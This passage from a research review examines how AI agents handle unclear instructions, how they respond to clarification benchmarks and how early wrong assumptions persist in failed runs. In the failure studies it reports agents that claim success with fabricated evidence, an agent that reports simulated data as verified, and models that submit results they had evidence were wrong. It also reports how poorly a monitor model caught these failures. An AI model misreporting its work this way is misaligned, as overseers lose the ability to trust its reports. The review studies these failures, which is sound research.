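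The smaller models' clarifying questions were also less useful. Their answers often varied because they didn't know the facts, and some then invented an ambiguity to explain the variation, for example by citing a film adaptation that doesn't exist. With a prompt that simply offered the three options, 53.5% of the questions that the small model OLMo2-7B chose to clarify were really ambiguous, compared with 57.1% of those it answered directly, so it would have done about as well by choosing at random. Gemini, the stronger model, answered directly more often but was much better at choosing when to ask. Of the questions it chose to clarify, 76.7% were ambiguous, compared with 52.8% of those it answered directly.

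Baan and colleagues tested five small open models and one larger model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so their results may not hold for current agents. But reasoning didn't reliably help in earlier work. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that were unanswerable, underspecified or based on false premises. Larger models were little better at abstaining, and training models to reason made them abstain 24% less on average. This was very worrying in 2025, when developers relied on such training for most of their progress. More recent models have done much better on a related test for agents.

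### HiL-Bench

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks that an agent can complete only by asking for help. Half involve changing a large body of software, and half involve answering a question by writing a database query in the language SQL. The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, started with tasks that strong models could already solve. Annotators then added three to five *blockers* to each, meaning gaps that prevent a correct solution. There are three kinds:

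- Missing information (42% of blockers). One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit.
- Ambiguous requests (36%). One task refers to "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently.
- Contradictions (22%). One task asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The answer to each blocker exists only in a list that the agent can't see. Annotators rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. The agent can question a simulated colleague, a language model that returns the answer if the question targets a specific blocker and "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a leaderboard for the test, the agent's instructions mention the colleague and tell it to ask when it can't resolve something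 alone, so the test doesn't depend on the agent thinking to ask unprompted.

Most blockers become visible only after work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the SQL tasks when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. Retrieved passages that support one reading may make a model less likely to ask, but exploring a database can reveal that the request is unclear. In one example, the user asked for the "overall" rating and the database had seven similar rating columns.

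To score the asking, the researchers combined two measures. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a real blocker, and *recall* is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

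An agent can't get a high Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each uncover a different blocker, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table shows the main results. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
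|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
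| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Trinh and colleagues report that overall performance fell from 75–89% when the agent had complete information to 4–24% when it had to decide whether to ask. They conclude that the models lacked judgement, since they could do the work once they had the facts.

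The fall is so steep partly because an agent fails a task if it leaves even one blocker unresolved. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in only 13% of attempts. The pass rate therefore makes the models look worse at noticing gaps than the recall figures do. But this strict standard is about right for misreadings, because an agent that settles three questions and gets the fourth wrong has misread the task.

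#### How the models differed

The GPT models asked only one or two questions per task. About half of those questions were useful, so the models' main problem was failing to notice that they needed to ask. In one SQL task, GPT-5.4 used a column called `economic_resilience` even though the documentation stated that no such column existed.

Gemini averaged 6.6 questions per SQL task, many of them too broad to get an answer. Claude was the best at asking on SQL tasks but much less accurate on software tasks, where only about a quarter of its questions addressed a blocker. On software tasks, every model had lower recall than Claude had on SQL tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because general engineering practice offers a plausible default for nearly everything. A model that knows more common practice may therefore have more defaults to use instead of asking.

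The researchers also describe Claude as a model that detects uncertainty without acting on it. In 9 of 20 SQL failures in which it pursued the wrong aim or made something up, Claude had clear evidence that its result was wrong and submitted it anyway. But Claude had no way to ask questions in those runs. When the models could ask, that share was 40% for Claude and 29–35% for the others, so the model families differ less than the description suggests. The samples are small, and a language model classified the failures.

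Trinh and colleagues see these patterns as properties of the models, but they ran every model in the same scaffold, and the scaffold can matter a great deal. *ClarEval* instructed eleven coding agents to ask about ambiguous problems. Their first questions covered 77% to 87% of the key points, but over a whole conversation the agents recovered anywhere from 39% to 95% of the missing technical constraints. Li and colleagues ran two different scaffolds, Aider and Codex, with GPT-5. Aider recovered 40% of the constraints and Codex 75%. A company may therefore be able to get better questions from its agent by changing the scaffold and keeping the same model.

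### Successive models on the same unclear tasks

The best evidence on whether models get better at asking for clarification as they become more capable comes from giving the same tasks to successive versions of a model. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) did this on a small scale, giving agents either the full or the shortened version of a request, with three different instructions about asking.

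| Instruction about asking | Claude Sonnet 3.5: failed to ask when needed | Claude Sonnet 4: failed to ask when needed | Claude Sonnet 3.5: asked needlessly | Claude Sonnet 4: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81% | 44% | 0% | 8% |
| Moderate encouragement | 9% | 42% | 24% | 10% |
| Strong encouragement | 10% | 18% | 36% | 3% |

With a neutral instruction, Sonnet 4 missed far fewer of the incomplete requests than the older Sonnet 3.5. When encouraged to ask questions, Sonnet 3.5 missed fewer, but it also asked much more often about requests that were already complete. With the best instruction for each model, Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time, a modest improvement on Sonnet 3.5's 84%. The wording of the instruction mattered more than the choice of model. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of the three instructions, even though it solved the complete versions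 about as well as Sonnet 4.

Progress on HiL-Bench has been much faster. In May 2026, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents with partial information scored no higher than around 30%. The table below gives leaderboard scores as of early December. The score appears to be the share of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts, with an error margin of roughly 3 to 6 points.

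| Model line | Scores of successive models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | 5.4: 9.7%; 5.5: 39.7%; 5.6 Sol: 32.3%; 6 Astra: 65.3% |
| Claude Opus | 4.6: 38.3%; 4.7: 41.7%; 4.8: 35.3%; 5: 57.0%; 5.5: 59.0% |
| Claude Fable | 5: 56.3%; 5.2: 77.3% |
| Kimi | K2.6: 18.7%; K3: 42.7%; K3.1 Pro: 61.3% |
| MiniMax | M2.5: 6.3%; M3: 38.3%; M3.1 Flash: 65.7% |

Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scored highest, at 79.7%. Some older models scored higher on the leaderboard than in the original paper (Opus 4.6 scored 38% instead of 24%), so the leaderboard scores can be compared only with each other. Every model line improved a lot, though not with every release. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 below Opus 4.7. DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored above the larger V4 Pro, 47.8% to 38.5%, although their error margins overlap.

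Better coding can't explain most of the rise. The GPT score rose nearly sevenfold, but the older models already passed most of these tasks when they had full information, so they had limited room to improve through coding alone. Trinh and colleagues report that in one step of that rise, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, recall went from 25% to 53% while precision stayed at 53%. GPT-5.5 noticed many more of the gaps without wasting a larger share of its questions. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had almost the same recall as Opus 4.6 and slightly lower precision.

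It is harder to tell whether the improvement came from general capability or from developers training their models to ask. Trinh and colleagues had already shown that training could make a small model better at asking, and two thirds of the benchmark's tasks are public. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks "focused questions when the answer could change the outcome". This is a company's account of its own product, but the model's HiL-Bench score is consistent with it, and it suggests that OpenAI cares about this behaviour. If deliberate training produced most of the improvement, the next generation won't necessarily improve unless developers keep training for it.

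Models also remain worse at asking for clarification than at ordinary coding. Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark of fully specified software work, but scored 57.0% on HiL-Bench. The benchmarks use different tasks and scaffolds, so the gap between the scores has no precise meaning, but they don't suggest that the problem has gone away.

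### From benchmark scores to the misreading rate

These benchmarks measure how agents respond to gaps, and $m$ also depends on how often real tasks have them. Let $u$ be the share of delegated tasks with a gap that matters, and $c$ the share of those in which the agent fills every such gap correctly, whether by guessing, investigating or asking. The rate of misreadings that come from unclear instructions is then

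$$m_u = u \times (1 - c)$$

HiL-Bench sets $u$ to 100% and measures $c$ for gaps that nobody could guess. The leaderboard is good evidence that $c$ has risen for such gaps, but it doesn't estimate $c$ in ordinary use. That figure could be higher, because many everyday gaps have an obvious answer and the benchmark's annotators excluded those. It could also be lower, because the benchmark's simulated colleague is always available, never gets annoyed and gives the exact answer to any well-aimed question.

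Real people are less helpful than simulated users. Zhou recorded 79 sessions with 19 people who each held facts that a planning agent needed. After the agent proposed an incorrect plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. The agents were also only somewhat better at uncovering facts that would change the best plan (39–52%) than similar-sounding facts that would not (32–41%).

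An agent also has to use the answers it gets. In *AMBIG-SWE*, Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its full-information performance when the instructions required it to ask, while the older DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 recovered only 59% and 54%. Kamiński and colleagues found that having a classifier decide when models should ask made the timing nearly right but didn't reliably improve the final answers. Most of the remaining shortfall came from how the models used the clarification.

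Nobody seems to have a good estimate of $u$, and it could change as people come to trust their agents. Suppose 10% of tasks have a gap that matters. If $c$ rises from 50% to 80%, the misreading rate falls from 5% to 2%. But if users then stop writing careful instructions because the new agent does so well without them, and $u$ rises to 25%, the rate returns to 5%.

Agents that handled every gap in their instructions perfectly would still misread some tasks, because they also misread clear instructions. The benchmarks here mostly don't test for this, but in one HiL-Bench task, the user asked for mentorship badges, and GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. The user had clearly specified the type of badge, so there was nothing to ask about.

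## How early wrong assumptions persist in failed agent runs

An agent that has misread its task can still correct itself partway through a run, which raises $r$, the share of misreadings corrected in time. Several research groups have read the full trajectories of failed runs to find the step where each went wrong and what the agent did next. They studied all kinds of wrong beliefs, including misread tasks.

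### When a failed run goes wrong

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, used Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent types commands into a computer terminal and automatic tests check the result. They ran seven models in three scaffolds each, for 21 systems in total, and kept the 89 tasks that all 21 had attempted. That left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run, and two people then read the run and decided the final labels.

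The annotators marked three steps in each failed run:

- $t_{\text{err}}$ is the step of the decisive error, the one that in hindsight determined that the run would fail.
- $t_{\text{lock}}$ is the point after which the agent never got back on course, which the researchers call lock-in.
- $t_{\text{obs}}$ is the first visible sign that something is wrong, such as an error message.

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so agents typically went wrong about a quarter of the way through and kept working long afterwards.

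Those medians make the time to recover look longer than it was. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in within a run was one step. In 39% of failed runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

Lock-in is judged in hindsight and means only that the agent didn't recover in that run. A person who checked the run at step 20 might have fixed the problem with one sentence.

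#### The website in the wrong directory

In one of the runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository. The command failed without printing anything. A successful move prints nothing either, so the agent assumed it had worked and started building in the wrong directory. By step 6 it had settled on that directory, and over the next 16 steps it wrote every page of the site there without an error. At step 23 it tried to record its work in Git, which returned an error because the directory wasn't a repository.

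This agent understood what to build and where the site belonged, but it was wrong about its own location. Its mistake was a false premise about the environment rather than a misreading of the task, though a misreading could easily develop the same way. Each page may have been good, so checking the pages one by one wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch failures as they happened. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs, cut at various points, and asked whether each run was already past lock-in. Its positive answers were correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. For false premises, adding the requirements raised the share it caught from 15% to 32%. It almost never raised the alarm before lock-in. A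 monitor in real use would also need the right requirements, because if it got them from an agent that had misread the task, it would compare the work with the wrong standard.

### What caused the decisive errors

The researchers assigned one cause to each failed run. They call a cause *epistemic* if the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted available information that it needed to avoid the error. Epistemic causes account for 57.9% of the failures. Competence causes, where the agent lacked the knowledge or skill, account for 32.8%, and environment causes account for most of the rest. The last column of the table applies the definition of misreading to each cause.

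| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs | Could it be a misread task? |
|---|---|---|
| False premise: acts on an unverified assumption | 30.7% | Yes, if the assumption concerns the task and not the machine |
| Neglected specification: ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% | Yes, if the agent never took the requirement in |
| Misinterprets a command's output | 4.4% | No |
| Continues despite contrary evidence | 4.1% | Only if the belief was about the task |
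| Acts before basic checks | 3.7% | Sometimes |
| Lacks the required knowledge | 24.0% | No |
| Has a sound strategy but can't carry it out | 8.8% | No |
| Something external blocks the task | 8.8% | No |
| Other | 0.6% | Unclear |

The four rows that could contain misreadings add up to 53%, so that is the upper limit on the share of misreadings. The true share is probably much lower, because Terminal-Bench's instructions have to be clear enough for automatic tests to check the result. They should therefore leave fewer gaps to fill with guesses than ordinary requests do.

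In the study's main example of a false premise, the agent also read its task correctly. The agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and found that the program wasn't installed. It concluded that it lacked permission, although a missing program isn't evidence of that. It then built the folder under the home directory instead, carefully setting the owner and access rules. The agent already knew where the folder belonged, so a reminder would have given it no new information.

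### What the agents did next

Few agents stopped once a run was past saving. The researchers classified each failed run by what took up most of its remaining steps:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
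| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The agents that repaired the wrong problem had detected a failure but misdiagnosed it. They then applied one plausible fix after another, which wasted more steps than any other behaviour. An agent whose query for churned users returns an absurdly long list might similarly add filters until the number looks reasonable, without rechecking the definition of "churned".

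Some agents fabricated evidence while mainly doing something else, so fabrication was more common than the last row shows. It occurred in 26% of failed runs. Of these fabrications, 84% began at or after lock-in, so they were mostly a response to failure and not its cause. An agent that has misread its task has less need to fabricate anything, since it can truthfully report that it finished the task as it understood it.

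In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered, usually within about 5 steps. Failed recovery attempts had a median length of 12 steps. Visible error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and, before lock-in, in only 37% of the failed ones.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that success depends less on avoiding errors than on acting on the signals that errors produce. That is plausible, but the result partly follows from how they sorted the runs. A run whose agent noticed and fixed an error would tend to end up among the successes, and some errors are easier to fix than others. The advice is also least useful for errors that produce no signal, and an agent that misreads its task but carries it out competently may see none.

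### Whether stronger systems made fewer such errors

Epistemic errors caused between 44% and 80% of the failures in each of the 21 systems. It would be a mistake to rank the systems by this share, because it depends on how often they fail for other reasons. A system that never lacked the skill for a task would have few failures, but nearly all of them would be epistemic. A better measure is the percentage of all runs that end in an epistemic failure:

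$$\text{epistemic failures per run} = (1 - \text{pass rate}) \times \text{epistemic share of failures}$$

With the OpenHands scaffold, for example, epistemic errors caused 44% of Qwen3 Coder's failures and 51% of GPT-5's, so Qwen seems to do better. But Qwen passed only 31% of its runs, against 45% for GPT-5. Epistemic failures therefore ended 30% of Qwen's runs and 28% of GPT-5's. The same calculation for every system, using the pass rates and shares that Zhao and colleagues report, gives these results:

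| Scaffold | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Devstral 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Coder | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSWE | 32% | 42% | 38% | 42% | 42% | 43% | 46% |
| OpenHands | 28% | 37% | 36% | 42% | 35% | 30% | 43% |
| Terminus2 | 38% | 48% | 34% | 36% | 40% | 36% | 35% |

GPT-5 with OpenHands had the highest pass rate and the fewest epistemic failures. Gemini with MiniSWE had the lowest pass rate, 19%, and nearly the most epistemic failures. These two results are consistent with the idea that capability reduces wrong beliefs.

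Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't fit this pattern. With Terminus2 it passed 40% of its runs, one of the better results, but epistemic errors ended 48% of them, the highest share of any system. With OpenHands it passed 35% of its runs, and epistemic errors ended 37%. The higher pass rate with Terminus2 came entirely from a drop in other kinds of failure, from 28% of runs to 12%.

Across the 21 systems, those with higher pass rates tend to have a slightly larger epistemic share of failures (a correlation of about 0.3) but fewer epistemic failures per run (about −0.4). The second correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that fails less often will tend to have fewer failures of every kind, and because the correlation almost disappears without GPT-5 in OpenHands and Gemini in MiniSWE. The scaffold mattered nearly as much as the model. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's rate by 10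 points and Claude's by 11, while the best and worst models within a scaffold differed by 14 or 15.

Since each failed run has only one decisive cause, competence failures can also hide epistemic ones. An agent that can't install the software at step 5 never reaches the point where a wrong belief would have made it fail. A more capable agent gets further and has more chances to fail this way, so its epistemic failures could rise even if it reasons better about each situation.

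The seven models date from 2025, and even the best system passed fewer than half its runs. Later models are much more capable, and we can't tell from these results whether their remaining failures look the same. The results also measure how often errors occur, not how much damage they do, so they are evidence about $m$ and $r$ but not $s$.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) provides limited evidence that size alone doesn't make a model more reliable. Roig, who works for the company that developed the benchmark, read 900 runs of three open models. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, did only marginally better on some tasks than Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion. DeepSeek V3.1 was clearly more reliable, which Roig attributes mainly to additional training, because an earlier model with the same architecture did worse. Recurring mistakes included guessing a database's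 structure instead of inspecting it, and substituting a plausible alternative when something the task named was missing.

### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

Wang and colleagues at Villanova University studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions and other information tasks. They asked whether anything in a run contradicted the error before it was too late. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run.

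In 68 runs (72%), some observation or message contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs and left it unused in 60 (88%). In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent ever mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

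Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a new plan or another attempt. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, and the same problem returned in another form.

This finding is less damning than it sounds, because the sample contains only failures. If an agent had noticed its error and removed it completely, the run would probably have succeeded and been excluded from the sample. Agents do correct themselves, as they did in 71% of successful Terminal-Bench runs. Some of the failed runs also had no chance to recover. In 55% of the 29 runs from Magentic-One, one of the systems in the sample, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the agent in charge, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

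Claude, a language model, did all the annotation using a written protocol, and the researchers report no check of its agreement with human annotators. They could, however, compare its timing with existing labels for 88 of the runs, in which people had already marked a decisive step. The step Claude marked as the origin fell within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. Claude marked an earlier step than people did in 37 runs, often because a wrong assumption was already in the plan before an agent acted on it. The timing therefore has some independent support, but the figures on unused evidence rest on Claude's judgement.

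#### Errors in the task itself

The clearest misunderstandings of the task are among the 13 runs that went wrong before work began. In 10 of these, a manager agent gave the worker agents a garbled version of the task or a different task. The workers may have understood their instructions, but the system was working on something the user hadn't asked for. In 8 of the 10, a later verification step also failed, which can happen when the verifier checks the answer against the same wrong task.

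These 13 runs are 14% of the sample, which is a rough estimate of the share of misread tasks. The true share could be lower, because some of the 13 began with a defective brief, or higher, because the largest class of errors, wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%), may include some plans based on a misreading. Fabricated facts and results, the next largest class (26%), are mostly a different problem.

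#### Which controls could have reached the errors

Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which controls could have both detected each error and reached the part of the system it affected. Several controls could qualify for the same run, but only one counted as the most direct.

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
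| Task contract fixing goal and scope at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
| Rules on permitted actions | 32% | 3 runs |
| Automatic tests | 21% | 8 runs |
| Protocol for handovers between agents | 19% | 4 runs |
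| Separating trusted from untrusted information | 4% | 1 run |
| Saving and restoring earlier states | 1% | 0 runs |

Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the table shows only what might have worked. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, if something had triggered it. But in 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule. Returning an agent to an earlier step doesn't correct a wrong brief, so the agent would make the same mistake again.

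The study can't show how harmful persistent errors become, because none of the runs damaged anything outside the test environment.

#### A newer model in an unfamiliar environment

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a stronger model than any in the Terminal-Bench study, also tended to settle early on a poor approach. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) placed models in environments with hidden rules. In one, the agent must turn on a set of lights, but each switch may affect several lights under rules the agent has to work out.

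The researchers read 47 of Gemini's failed runs. In 38, it settled on an inferior strategy without testing alternatives. In 27, it failed to use information it had already gathered, and in 13, it kept repeating invalid actions despite being told they had failed. Poor planning contributed to only 2. When Xu and colleagues stated the hidden rules of the lights, the leading models solved nearly every puzzle.

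The goal was clear throughout, so the agents didn't misread these tasks. But an agent that must discover what a company means by "churned" faces a similar problem, since it has to form a guess, look for evidence against it, and drop it if the evidence contradicts it. Better planning would help little if the agent stopped looking after its first guess.

### How often misunderstood instructions cause failure

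None of these studies isolates misread tasks. The HORIZON benchmark, by Wang and colleagues, comes closer because one of its failure categories covers instructions that were unclear to begin with and clear ones that the agent only partly understood. The team collected 3,132 runs of two models and used a language model to classify the 1,995 failures. The classifier's labels agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40 failures.

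Instruction failures made up 25.9% of the failures on operating-system tasks, in which the agent works with files and commands. They were much rarer elsewhere. Planning errors accounted for 75% of failures on web tasks, 79% on database tasks and 95% on robot tasks. The difference may reflect the tasks as much as the agents, since an instruction to stack coloured cubes is harder to misunderstand than a request to tidy up file permissions.

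Instruction failures made up 16.5% of all Claude's failures and 23.4% of its failures on operating-system tasks. The operating-system figures are inconsistent if each failure has only one label. The share for both models combined was 25.9%, so the GPT model's share must have been higher than that. But planning and memory errors account for 82.3% of the GPT model's failures on those tasks, which leaves at most 17.7% for instruction failures.

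It is unclear which models the paper tested. The main text names GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but a chart caption gives the same success rates for two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results therefore can't be used to compare a weaker model with a stronger one.

The category also only roughly matches misreading. In one example, an agent was asked for the total number of files and directories but gave only the number of files, which could well be a misreading. In another, a robot arm moved to a fixed position, assuming the red cube was there, without checking the object's colour. That agent knew which cube to pick up but was wrong about where it was.

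### Guesses that survive a correction

In most of these runs, nobody corrected the agent. Research on conversations shows what can happen when the missing information arrives only after the model has guessed.

The best-known experiment is in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025). They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into fragments. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per message.

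When an instruction was split across several messages, the 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they received it complete, even though they had all the information by the end of the conversation. The new wording didn't cause the loss, since the models kept 95% of their original performance when the same fragments arrived together in one message. In the longer conversations, they tended to fill gaps with assumptions, offer a full solution too early and keep relying on it after new facts had made it wrong.

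Stronger models did not keep a larger share of their original performance. GPT-4.1 kept 61.8% of its original score and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%, although Llama's lower original score left less room for a drop. Two models trained to reason step by step deteriorated in similar ways to the others and wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions.

Laban and colleagues then tried restating every fact in a final message. GPT-4o had scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 with split ones. The restatement raised its score to only 76.6. The model now had all the facts in one message, so the earlier conversation, including its own wrong answers, was probably still causing errors. Similarly, after a user explains that "churned" means a lapsed contract, an agent might correct its last query but leave in place a table it had built with the old definition.

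*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this interpretation. It argues that a tentative answer to an incomplete question isn't simply a mistake, and that the simulated users were unusually passive. They supplied the next fact without saying that the model's assumption was wrong, and models often took this as confirmation. Real users do sometimes object, and the coding sessions collected by Tang and colleagues contain thousands of corrections. The experiment is therefore probably better evidence of how models respond when a user adds information than when a user plainly rejects their assumption.

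#### Newer models

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, most of them newer than those in the original study.

The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for the small model Qwen3-14B. The drops were smallest for the two newest models, Luna and Grok, which is mildly encouraging. But Grok's score fell more than Luna's, even though Grok had the highest score with complete instructions.

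The researchers also tested whether a model's own earlier replies had caused the failures. In failed conversations, they replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged" and let the model continue with the same user messages. On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, at least one such replacement turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations (48.4%).

Some of these reversals were probably luck. Li and colleagues tried about six replacements per conversation, and when they repeated a selection of the most influential ones, only 72% had the same kind of effect all three times. When they replaced all the earlier replies at once, 51% of the failed conversations succeeded, but 15% of the successful ones failed. Earlier replies contain useful reasoning as well as bad guesses, and replacing them all removes both.

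Longer reasoning doesn't seem to stop models from acting too soon. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, found that models produced ready-to-use output before the conditions for it were met, and that longer thinking reduced this only slightly.

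## Wrong premises and step-by-step errors in long tasks

An agent can fail a long task by making one slip among hundreds of steps, or by carrying out every step correctly for the wrong purpose. Greater capability reduces slips, which helps the agent finish longer tasks but also helps it finish the wrong task if it has misread what was asked. A simple probability model gives a rough estimate of each effect.

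### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the run. It gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and all $n$ steps of a task right with probability $p^n$. To find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, set $p^n = 0.5$ and take logarithms:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

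That is about 69 steps when $p$ is 0.99, 693 when it is 0.999, and 6,931 when it is 0.9999. When $p$ is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

People have drawn opposite lessons from this. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 slide deck. He titled one slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", because under those assumptions any error rate above zero eventually ruins a long enough run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) instead emphasizes that small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long.

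### Adding up numbers

Sinha and colleagues also tested how well the assumptions hold. They gave models a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word in a set a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the prompt contained both the plan and the facts, a model could only go wrong in carrying out the plan.

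Five of the seven open models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. With a constant $p$, that would mean an accuracy of about 95% per turn. Qwen3-32B started well above that, so its accuracy fell during the task.

Longer conversations are generally harder for models, so Sinha and colleagues tested whether models' own earlier mistakes also made them less accurate. They rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they also got worse when errors were added.

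Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. This probably doesn't protect an agent that has misread its task. An agent building on files it wrote an hour ago can't ignore them, and has no reason to if it judges them correct.

The researchers then looked for the longest list of numbers that each model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple model, those lengths correspond to accuracies per step of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini. GPT-5's list is 18 times as long as Gemini's, even though their accuracies per step differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

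All these models are from 2025, and adding numbers is very different from real work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They note that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure of capability, the *time horizon*, is the closest thing to $n_{1/2}$ for real software tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. METR times people doing each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the task's length.

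METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the time horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's latest update, published in November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time in the earlier plot as four months. If the simple model held, each doubling would mean agents had halved their error rate per hour of human-equivalent work.

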